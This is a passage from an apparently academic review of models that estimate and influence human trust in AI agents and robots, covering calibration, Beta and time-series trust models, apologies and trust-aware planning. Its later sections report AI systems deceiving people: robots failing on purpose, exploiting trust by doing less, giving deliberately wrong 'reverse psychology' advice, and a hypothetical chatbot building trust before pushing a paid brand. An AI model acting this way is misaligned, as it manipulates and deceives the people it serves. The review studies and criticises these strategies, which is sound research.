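Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that continuously compares a person's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. The system used subjective logic to estimate each person's trust from whether they accepted each answer and how they rated it. It estimated the chatbot's trustworthiness with a related method that combines conflicting evidence without discarding strong negative items. It then subtracted the chatbot's score from the person's. A gap above a small threshold counted as overtrust, and a gap equally far below zero counted as undertrust.

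A researcher entered the evidence about the chatbot by hand, rather than the chatbot gathering it, and decided whether each event was good or bad and how severe it was. The researcher also secretly introduced flaws and corrections. The chatbot's starting score of 0.925 came from a general test of the underlying language model, while people's starting scores averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began in "undertrust" before anyone had used the chatbot. In one legal session, a deliberate flaw lowered the chatbot's score to 0.730 and narrowed the gap from 0.267 to 0.072, so the user looked better calibrated even though the chatbot had become worse.

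Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, expecting the system to intervene most readily there. But it would have intervened in a smaller share of steps in legal tasks (64%) than in hiring (69%) or finance (82%), because the gaps in legal tasks were smaller. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust where the researchers used them. However, the scoring counted every correction as good evidence about the chatbot, so the gap could close without any change in the person.

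The estimate of the person's trust did not change after 16 of 25 deliberate flaws. People may still have noticed these flaws. Acceptance of answers made up about 85% of the estimate and ratings only 15%, so it measures reliance more than trust. The questionnaire that set the starting score also counted greater concern about privacy as greater trust, because nobody had reverse-scored those items.

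Subtracting one score from another also discards how much evidence each score is based on, which subjective logic was meant to preserve. A person with no experience of the chatbot and one with plenty of mixed experience can have the same score, though an explanation might help only one of them. Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should compare the evidence behind the scores.

### How well the models describe people

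All these models fit a party that can choose whether to rely on another. Marsh assumes this explicitly, and in Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, the trusting party's beliefs lead to a decision to delegate. A woman whose food benefits depend on Florida's eligibility system makes no such decision. Subjective logic could still represent her opinion of the system, since an opinion does not require a choice, but a cooperation threshold would not apply because she cannot choose whether to cooperate.

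The models differ in the evidence they can use. Reputation scores use only a record of past dealings. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model can also include a claimant's distrust of the company behind an agent. It represents this distrust as a belief that the agent will not act for her, but has no rule for how strong that belief should be.

Simple counting ignores the order of events, so eight successes followed by eight failures produce the same opinion as the reverse, though most people would surely think better of an agent that was improving. In Marsh's model, trust depends on memory. An optimistic agent uses the highest level of trust it can remember, so its trust can drop suddenly when it forgets a good experience, even if its partner has done nothing wrong. Testing whether human trust follows either pattern requires models fitted to people's own trust ratings.

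Models that count failures handle moral expectations worst, because they treat a false legal declaration the same way as a mistyped phone number. Centeio Jorge and colleagues include integrity but define it as similarity of values, so two swindlers with the same priorities would rate each other's integrity as high. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model comes closer, because it can distinguish an agent that could not leave the declaration to the claimant from one that could have done so but signed anyway. However, it does not represent the claimant's right to sign for herself.

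## How successes and failures change trust

A caseworker sees hundreds of entries a day from a form-filling agent, but she will not fill in a questionnaire after each one. Researchers have therefore built models that predict a person's trust from the agent's record and use occasional ratings to correct the prediction. These models resemble the ones software agents use to judge one another, but they have to match the trust people report, even when it changes in ways a designer would not choose.

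### A running level of trust

In an influential 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Its two pumps and heater could each work automatically or by hand, and people rated their trust after every trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply when faults appeared in trials 26 and 40.

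Lee and Moray turned these ratings into a time-series model, which predicts the next value in a series from earlier ones. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, give it as:

Trust(t) = φ₁Trust(t − 1) + A₁Performance(t) + A₁φ₂Performance(t − 1) + A₂Fault(t) + A₂φ₃Fault(t − 1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number, performance is the plant's output, fault records whether a pump failed, and a(t) is random variation. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the ratings. The most important is φ₁, the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. If φ₁ is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points, the loss shrinks to 1.6 points after one more trial and to about 1 point after three, leaving aside the fault's separate effect on the next trial. Recent events therefore affect trust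 more than older ones.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) found that a more complicated version of this simple form added little for any participant. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a hidden grid alongside software agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they had found. Taking earlier trials into account moderately improved predictions, and the time-series model worked better for the group whose agents' ability changed from one trial to the next.

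Yang and colleagues measured how much each correct or wrong recommendation changed people's trust. In their experiment, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. They gave an answer, saw an automated recommendation, answered again and learned whether the final answer was right. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100. On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

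Trust fell by 5.0 points when a wrong recommendation led someone to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they ignored it. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, so people partly judged it by the outcome. A caseworker who catches an agent's error on a form may likewise forgive it more easily than one who submits the form and learns of the error later.

Failures lower trust more than successes raise it, which researchers call a negativity bias. This difference alone does not prove that people are biased. If an agent is right 80% of the time, it succeeds four times for every failure, so each failure must lower trust four times as much as each success raises it for trust to stay level.

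### Reading trust from behaviour

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek developed OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model. It treats trust as hidden and infers it partly from people's actions. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, tested it on people supervising a simulated drone that followed coastlines and roads. They could take over the controls whenever the drone strayed.

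OPTIMo works in short steps, for example of three seconds, and keeps a probability for each possible level of trust between 0 and 1. At each step, it first shifts these levels according to the robot's performance, which runs from 0 (failing) to 1 (working):

expected trust = previous trust + b + c × performance + d × change in performance

It then adjusts this estimate using the person's behaviour. If she takes the controls, it lowers the probability of trust levels at which she would rarely do so. The estimate narrows further when she occasionally rates her trust or presses a button to report that it has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

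For one user, Xu estimated b at −0.0089, c at 0.0153 and d at 0.0029. The user's trust rose by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good performance, fell by 0.0118 when a failure began, and fell by 0.0089 for every further three seconds of failure. At these rates, half a minute of failure lowers trust by about 0.09, and regaining that amount takes about 43 seconds of good performance.

The same user took over even when trust was surprisingly high. In OPTIMo, the chance of a takeover is 99.6% when trust is steady at 0.8 and almost zero when it is steady at 0.9. Another person might leave the robot alone at 0.5, so the model needs separate constants for each user. Takeovers also depend on people's confidence in their own skill, which OPTIMo represents only as a fixed tendency to intervene.

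Xu trained the model on the first five recorded sessions of 21 people and tested it on their last five. Xu measured root-mean-square error, the typical gap between predicted and reported trust, with extra weight for large gaps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.12 with one estimate per session and 0.16 with one every three seconds. Versions of Lee and Moray's model with separate constants for each person had errors of 0.27 and 0.32. A version with the same constants for everyone had an error of 0.14, but it used a measure of performance that a working robot would not usually have.

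Xu also told participants to disregard the robot's intentions and judge only its performance. OPTIMo therefore leaves moral expectations out of trust, which is reasonable for a drone following a coastline but not for an agent that signs legal declarations.

### The Beta model

The Beta Reputation System gives every good or bad dealing the same weight. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use the same kind of mathematics but let each person weigh successes and failures differently:

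trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The model describes each person with four numbers: w_s, w_f and the starting values of α and β, which represent what the person expected beforehand.

Suppose that α is 100, β is 50, w_s is 20 and w_f is 50:

- Trust now is 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67.
- After a success, it is 120 ÷ 170 = 0.71.
- After a failure, it is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50.

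With ten times as much experience, α is 1,000 and β is 500. Trust is still 0.67, but a failure now lowers it only to 0.65. Each new result matters less as experience grows, so trust settles. In Lee and Moray's model, by contrast, a fault lowers trust by the same number of points whether it is the first or the hundredth.

The level at which trust settles follows from the same rules. If an agent is right a share r of the time, then after n tasks α has grown by n × r × w_s and β by n × (1 − r) × w_f. When n is large, the starting values hardly matter and n cancels out:

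settled trust = r × w_s ÷ (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

For an agent that is right 90% of the time, this is 18 ÷ (18 + 5), or 0.78. More experience will not close the gap between trust and reliability, because errors continue at the same rate and each still counts two and a half times as much as a success. If the weights were equal, trust would settle at 0.90, even though a single failure would still lower trust nine times as much as a success raised it. The lasting undertrust therefore comes from the unequal weights and not from how far trust drops after each failure.

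The table compares these predictions with the average ratings that Yang and colleagues' participants gave after 40 trials, converted to the same scale.

| Agent is right | Settled trust in the model | Average rating after 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Trust is lower than reliability in every row, but the gap is smaller in the experiment than in the model. The weights of 20 and 50 are only illustrative, and trust may not have settled after 40 trials. A rating of 0.82 may also reflect caution about the consequences of an error, rather than an expectation that the agent will be right 82% of the time. That caution can be sensible, but it is better to account for the consequences of errors when deciding whether to rely on the agent than when estimating how often it is right.

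Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' threat warnings. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model started from the patterns of the other 38, learned from the person's first 10 ratings and then received only every tenth rating. Its error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

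Guo and Yang compared the Beta model with reduced versions of its two rivals that used only the robot's performance history, so OPTIMo ran without the data on takeovers that it was designed to use. The result supports the Beta model when the agent's record is the main evidence available. The model's accuracy also depends on asking people for ratings fairly often, since its error rose from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Guo and Yang did not test the simplest prediction, that trust stays at the person's last rating, which could have done quite well because most people's trust settled early.

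The 39 people fell into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust in line with the drones' record until it settled, as the model predicts. "Oscillators" kept swinging widely in their trust, and "disbelievers" had little trust throughout. Four people almost always reported very low trust.

An average can hide these differences. If half the staff in an office raise their trust by 10 points and the rest do not change theirs, the average rise is 5 points, although no one's trust rose by that amount. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) therefore separates whether a person's reported belief about an AI changes at all from how much it changes. People whose belief has not changed may be little affected by further successes and may need a different kind of evidence.

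### Trust that spreads between colleagues

People also learn about an agent from one another. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extend the Beta model to teams (the name stands for "trust inference and propagation"). Direct experience changes α and β much as before. When a teammate reports their own trust in a robot, the listener adds to α if the report is higher than their own trust and to β if it is lower. The amount added is:

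k × trust in the teammate × gap between the two levels of trust

The constant k sets how strongly the listener responds to reports. Suppose that Maya's α is 60 and her β is 40, so her trust in an agent is 0.60. Her trust in Tom is 0.80, k is 50, and Tom reports 0.90, which is 0.30 above her own trust in the agent. She adds 50 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 12 to α, and her trust rises to 72 ÷ 112, or 0.64. If Tom had reported 0.30, she would have added 12 to β and her trust would have fallen to 0.54. The model assumes that teammates report honestly, but even an honest report from Tom could raise Maya's trust for no good reason if he trusts the agent only because he never notices its errors.

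Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people work with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone and then heard their partner's rating of the other. The model's error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 when the model left out the effect of teammates' reports.

That is a clear improvement, but the researchers measured how well the model fitted ratings it had already used, not how well it predicted new ones. The full model also has two more constants for each person and drone, which would improve the fit somewhat even if trust did not spread. The model is still a promising way to describe trust among clients who never use an agent themselves. Their trust could rise with the caseworker's, as the speaker in the Riverside trial suggested, and under the model it would rise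 more among clients who trust the caseworker.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

A caseworker cannot use a single level of trust in an agent to decide which of its entries to check. Many AI systems give a confidence figure with each answer, but the figure is useful only if people know how to interpret it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for misleading figures.

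In the experiment, 200 people watched coloured dots move for a second. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence. People judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so people could improve their judgements only by learning what the confidence figures meant. For some people the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, for others it was too high or too low, and for the rest it was reversed, so that high confidence usually meant a wrong answer. The AI was right half the time in every condition.

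| AI's stated confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fair guide | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then:

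log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers the person's estimate whatever the AI's confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly the person responds to differences in that confidence. It is 0 for someone who ignores them and negative for someone who thinks the AI is less likely to be right when it is more confident. People started with average values of about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w, so when the AI stated 50% confidence, they expected it to be right about 65% of the time.

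After each trial, the person compares the result g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with v and adjusts both values:

new b = b + rate for b × (g − v)

new w = w + rate for w × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Suppose someone with these starting values meets an overconfident AI. It gives an answer with 90% confidence, and the person expects it to be right 89% of the time, but the answer is wrong. In the overconfident condition, the average rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust (b) and 0.05 for sensitivity (w), so the person's baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and their sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI states 90% confidence, the person expects it to be right about 82% of the time.

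Baseline trust responded more strongly to wrong answers when the AI was overconfident, but more strongly to right answers when it was underconfident (a rate of 0.51 against 0.14). People seem to have paid most attention to the most informative results. This is hard to reconcile with fixed weights for successes and failures, like Guo and Yang's, at least when an agent reports its confidence.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. By the last 20 trials, 44% of the people in that condition were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Their average sensitivity to the AI's confidence figures ended at almost exactly 0, so they had stopped relying on the figures but had not learned to use them in reverse.

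The conditions favoured learning, because a perfect judge could have scored 97% from the confidence figures alone and feedback came immediately after each of the 50 trials. People may therefore adapt to an overconfident agent when they can check its work, such as phone numbers it fills in, but not when they never discover its mistakes.

### Mistakes, dishonesty and apologies

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) draws on research that separates failures of competence from failures of honesty. An agent that copies a phone number wrongly has failed in competence. If it states that a claimant has applied for a Social Security number without knowing whether she has, its honesty is also in question. After a failure of competence, the most effective repair is to show that one can find and fix the problem. This is less reassuring after a lie, because the ability to tell the truth was never in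 doubt.

The Beta model would add w_f to β in both cases. A designer could give dishonesty a larger weight, but dishonesty can also change the value of earlier successes. If the woman with hay fever learns of the payment behind the chatbot's recommendation, she has reason to reconsider its earlier recommendations too, but in the model they would stay in α as successes.

Apologies are another problem for models that use only the agent's record, because an apology can raise trust before the agent performs any better. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot that delivered materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. When the robot apologised and showed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, the recovery was 38%. These figures don't separate the effect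 of the words from that of the face, but the Beta model predicts no recovery until the next success.

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise for the future and a request for forgiveness. It cites evidence that expressing regret helps trust recover and that explanations help to maintain it. Overall, though, results for apologies, denials and promises are mixed. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, suggest that this may be partly because people differ in how much of a mind they think a robot has. A robot's expression of regret may do little to restore the trust of someone who believes that robots cannot feel regret.

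The evidence also conflicts on whether a robot should accept the blame. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* describes research in which apologies for failures of competence restored more trust when they accepted blame than when they pointed to an outside cause. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which the most effective explanation was an outside cause. Both results are plausible, because accepting blame suggests honesty, while an outside cause gives people a reason to expect better next time. In either case, the robot deserves the trust it regains only if its account is true. If a delivery robot blames the room number it was given, for example, that number must really have been wrong.

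Attempts to repair trust work less well after repeated failures. *When Robots Say No* cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which no strategy restored trust to its earlier level after several failures, and none fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity. The failures came close together, which may have left too little time for trust to recover. Promises carry an extra risk. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler repairs.

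An apology from a language model may also be a poor guide to what the model will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines AI agents that apologise to one another in a game where each can cooperate or defect. It warns that a model may say it is apologising to repair trust and then defect. If an agent has ticked a legal declaration for a claimant, a setting that stops it from doing so again would protect her better than an apology.

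### Late errors, updates and long tasks

Guo and Yang's model assumes that an agent's ability is constant and that people learn immediately whether each task succeeded. But a benefits application can look successful for weeks before the office finds an error. In the earlier example, a claimant who counts the application as a success raises her trust from 0.67 to 0.71. If she later adds a failure, her trust falls to 120 ÷ 220, or 0.55. The model has no rule for also removing the mistaken success, which would lower her trust to 0.50.

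Errors that nobody notices can turn undertrust into overtrust. Suppose that an agent gets 10 fields in every 100 wrong but a caseworker notices only 2, so it seems to her to be right 98% of the time. With a weight of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, her trust settles at 0.95. This is higher than the agent's actual success rate of 90%, even though she gives failures more weight. If the agent makes more errors for some groups of clients than for others, the groups' trust can also settle at different levels.

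Trust affects what people notice. A caseworker who trusts the agent checks less, finds fewer errors and so has more reason to trust it. Someone who has stopped using the agent will not see it improve. Participants' trust could not diverge in this way in Guo and Yang's data, because the experiment kept showing them new results.

Software updates cause a different problem. Like a reputation score, the Beta model ignores the order of events. Suppose the person in the example has seen an agent complete 1,000 tasks, 90% correctly. An update then makes it fail ten times in a row. The model predicts that trust will fall only from 0.78 to 0.77, though most people would surely be alarmed. Lee and Moray's model would respond much faster, because it gives old results less weight, but it would also keep reacting strongly to isolated errors by an agent that has not changed.

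A designer could compromise by dividing both α and β by ten after a major update. Trust would still start at 0.78, but ten failures would then lower it to 0.64. This works only if the operator announces the update, and it does not help with agents that change gradually as they remember more about a user. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) argues that older models of trust in automation capture only part of what happens with such systems, because the person and the system keep changing in response to each other.

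Long tasks provide very little evidence to learn from. Li and Steyvers' participants received feedback 50 times in about nine minutes, whereas a claimant who delegates a whole application may get one result, weeks later. If the office refuses it, she may not know whether the agent made a mistake or she was never eligible. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates the Beta model throughout a task, using a continuous measure of performance instead of a single success or failure. That suits a robot working beside someone, but people usually delegate a task to avoid watching every step, and their trust cannot respond to steps they don't see.

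With so few results from the task itself, people are likely to judge the agent by its other work. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) found that trust carries over more between tasks that people think are similar. A claimant may trust an agent with her benefits form because it once filled in a library card application correctly. The two forms may look alike to her, but only the benefits form requires a legal declaration.

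## Agents that estimate and influence a person's trust

Trust carries over between similar tasks, so an agent that can estimate a person's trust can use the estimate to decide what to do next. For example, a form-filling agent might complete the easy fields first and leave the difficult income section until the caseworker has stopped watching every entry. Whether this helps the caseworker depends on how well the agent can complete the income section.

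The usual tool for this kind of planning is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses a series of actions. Each action earns a reward, a number for how good the result is, and moves the world to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a POMDP, the agent cannot see part of the state, so it keeps a probability for each possible value of the hidden part and updates these probabilities after each observation. Solving a POMDP means finding the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward on average.

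### Clearing a table

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) treated a person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, as the hidden part of the state and called the model a trust-POMDP. Their robot clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. It reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets the robot continue or steps in and picks up the object. The visible part of the state is which objects are still on the table.

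Trust changes with the robot's performance:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation

The constants α and β differ for each outcome, such as the robot lifting the can, the robot dropping it or the person stepping in. Chen and colleagues estimated these constants using data from 222 people who did the task online with videos of the robot. Failures lowered trust most when it had been high. Another rule, such as the Beta model, could replace this one.

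Trust then affects whether the person steps in:

b = S(γ × trust + η)

chance of leaving the robot alone = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

Here b is how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed, and γ and η are constants for each object. The function S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The table gives the rewards, which the participants also knew.

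| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot's chance of success is p, leaving it alone with the can is worth 2p − 4(1 − p), or 6p − 4. When p is above 2/3, this is better than stepping in. For the glass, the value is 12p − 9, so p has to be above 3/4. Dropping a bottle carries no penalty, so leaving the robot alone with one is worthwhile at any chance of success.

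Suppose a person thinks the robot has a 70% chance of succeeding with each object. The model predicts that they will step in 33% of the time for a bottle, 45% for the can and 65% for the glass. If they come to think the chance is 90%, the figure for the glass drops to 14%. The formula works less well for bottles, because it predicts that people will step in 27% of the time even when they consider the robot perfect and gain nothing by doing so.

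If nobody steps in, a robot that always succeeds earns 8 points whatever order it handles the objects in, so the order matters almost entirely because of how people react. A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass because the glass is worth the most, and a wary person stops it. The trust-POMDP robot starts with the bottles, where even a wary person has little reason to interfere, and leaves the glass until trust is higher.

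Chen and colleagues compared these two robots in an online experiment, in which 201 people watched videos, and in a laboratory experiment with 20 people and a real robot. The robot never failed in either experiment. Online, people's intervention rate with the trust-POMDP robot was 54% lower in relative terms for the can and 31% lower for the glass. With the real robot, nobody intervened for the can, and the rate for the glass was 71% lower, also in relative terms. The trust-POMDP robot also earned significantly more points in both experiments.

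However, average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The robot seems to have benefited more from leaving the risky object until people trusted it than from building extra trust. A fixed rule of starting with the bottles might have worked just as well, since the experiments compared the plan only with a robot that started with the glass. People were right to trust this robot, but a few successes with sealed bottles are weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass.

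### Failing on purpose

In a separate analysis with only simulated people, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, so letting it handle the glass without intervening was worth −7.8 points on average. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3.

The resulting plan starts with the can, to find out how much the person trusts the robot. If the person steps in, trust is probably low already, and the robot has no need to fail on purpose. If the person leaves it alone, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will probably step in when it reaches for the glass. Failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person more than about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the robot alone with the glass. With the original reward for bottles, that threshold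 would be 38 percentage points, so the plan depends heavily on the low reward for bottles.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. More trust is therefore not always better, but the comparison does not show that the robot had to deceive anyone. The task required it to reach for every object, including a glass it would almost certainly drop. Chen and colleagues point out that their robot arm cannot speak, but a robot that could leave the glass to the person or show a warning light would not need the deception.

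Their model also assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who discovered the deliberate failures would have good reason to start expecting deception, and the model cannot represent that change.

### When the goals differ

Chen and colleagues gave the robot and the person the same rewards, so correcting the person's trust helped them both. The robot moved the bottles first to build trust before reaching for the glass. If their rewards differ, an agent can use the same kind of plan to exploit the person's trust. For example, an operator paid to recommend a brand of nasal spray could have its chatbot answer other questions accurately for weeks and mention the brand only once the chatbot's estimate of the user's trust was high.

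*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example in which a robot and a person have two turns to set a table. In each turn, either one, but not both, can carry up to two plates. Each gains a point for every plate on the table. The robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries in a turn, and the person loses 0.25 times the square of the number they carry.

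If the person knows how many points the robot loses by carrying plates, the robot carries two each turn. It finishes with 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4 points and the person with 4. If the person does not know this and trusts the robot to act straightforwardly, the robot carries one plate and stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more plates. The robot then finishes with 2.8 points, 0.4 more than in the first case, and the person with 2, which is 2 fewer.

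This behaviour is hard to detect because the robot has not said anything false or failed at anything. Suspicion protects the person only if they already have good reason to think carrying is easy for the robot. Losey and Sadigh also see a benevolent use for the behaviour, because a robot that does less could encourage people who rely on it too much to do more for themselves.

### Robots that adopt a person's values

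A natural remedy is to have the robot learn what the person cares about and pursue that. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which students searched 40 sites in a simulated town. At each site, the system recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, but students who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health, so they had to weigh health against time.

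The system had three versions. One kept its own priorities and assumed that the student shared them. Another estimated the student's priorities from their choices, but used this estimate only to predict what the student would do. The third, adaptive version also adopted the estimated priorities as its own.

| Average trust (0 to 1) | Own priorities | Learns but does not adopt | Learns and adopts |
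|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting estimate (30 students) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| No starting estimate (24 students) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Adapting made no difference to trust when the system started with a good estimate from earlier participants, because there was little to correct. Students in this condition said they would rely less on the adaptive version than on the one that kept its own priorities, possibly because the adaptive version was less predictable. Without a starting estimate, adapting raised trust considerably, but knowing a student's priorities without adapting to them had almost no effect.

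The extra trust did not come with a significant improvement in performance. Students who started without the estimate followed about 36 of the adaptive version's 40 recommendations, compared with 28 or 29 for the others, but they had enough information to choose well without its advice. They may have trusted it largely because it recommended what they would have done anyway. In a benefits office, an agent that learned to copy a caseworker's habits could gain trust the same way while repeating the caseworker's mistakes.

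Simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) suggest that shared values matter for trust mainly when the risk is high. Suppose a person gives health a weight of 0.7 and time 0.3, the system weights them equally, and an injury and the delay from getting protection each cost 10 points. If the chance of a gunman is 30%, going in unprotected costs the person 0.7 × 10 × 0.3 = 2.1 points on average, less than the 3 points for the delay. The system also recommends going in, so the difference in values doesn't show. At 70%, going in unprotected costs the person 4.9 points, so they want protection, but the system still recommends going in without it.

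Matching values do not guarantee trust either. In the simulations, a very cautious person had little trust in an equally cautious system when threats were rare, because the person judged each recommendation by its outcome and most precautions turned out to be unnecessary.

### Reverse psychology

An agent may benefit from manipulating a person even when they share a goal. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a similar search under two assumptions about people with low trust. Under the first, they ignore the robot and use their own judgement, so the robot gains nothing by misleading them. Under the second, they do the opposite of what it recommends, so very low trust is as useful to the robot as high trust. The robot can then lower their trust further with bad advice before recommending the opposite of what it wants them to do.

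To counter this, the researchers added a reward for gaining trust that shrinks as the mission goes on. By their formula, it is worth about 30 points at the first of 15 sites and 0.04 at the last. The reward stopped most of the manipulation, but not when only one interaction remained, as would be the case for a claimant who uses an agent for a single application.

Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, found the same behaviour in a simulated card game and tried a different remedy. A player and a robot team up against an opponent who may lie about which cards he has put face down. The robot knows whether the opponent is lying and advises the player whether to challenge him. When the researchers rewarded the robot only for the team's results, it learned to give wrong advice to a player who distrusted it, so that the player would make the right choice.

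A distrustful player is more likely to discover that the robot's advice was wrong when the opponent is lying. In that case, the robot advises against a challenge, the player challenges anyway, and the cards reveal the lie. When the opponent is honest, the robot advises a challenge, the player declines, and the cards stay face down. ToP-ToM adds a reward for the player's trust whenever that trust is low.

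| Successful uses of reverse psychology | Cards reveal it | Cards stay face down |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for team results only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Constant extra reward for trust | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 192 | 1,468 |

ToP-ToM nearly eliminated deception that the player could discover, but deception the player could not discover more than tripled compared with the robot that had no reward for trust. This is to be expected when a robot is rewarded for trust instead of honesty, since undiscovered deception does not reduce trust. ToP-ToM also made the advice worse. When trust was low, the player made the right decision 42% of the time with ToP-ToM, compared with 53% with random advice. Yu and colleagues nevertheless present ToP-ToM as a good balance between trust and performance.

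Neither study tested these robots on people. If people ignore a robot they distrust, a robot that expects them to do the opposite of what it advises will mislead them without benefit. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, this kind of mistaken assumption lowered the team's score when trust started low.

### Persuasion in conversation

Chatbots can influence people much more directly than a robot that rearranges its tasks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the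 average donation by about 7 pence and AI by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

These experiments measured persuasion, not trust, but one result is a serious problem for models in which trust falls after failures. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). A chatbot could make false claims throughout a conversation, including about its own reliability, without losing trust.

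AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, and researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. A chatbot that someone consults every day has many more chances to persuade them, but nobody has yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

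### Disclosure, consent and bans

One way to test an attempt to influence trust is to ask whether it would still work if the person knew about it. Starting with the bottles would still work, because a person who knows why the robot does this can still learn from watching it succeed. Deliberate failure would stop working, because people learn nothing about a robot's skill from a dropped bottle once they know that it drops bottles on purpose. The trick with the plates also depends on secrecy.

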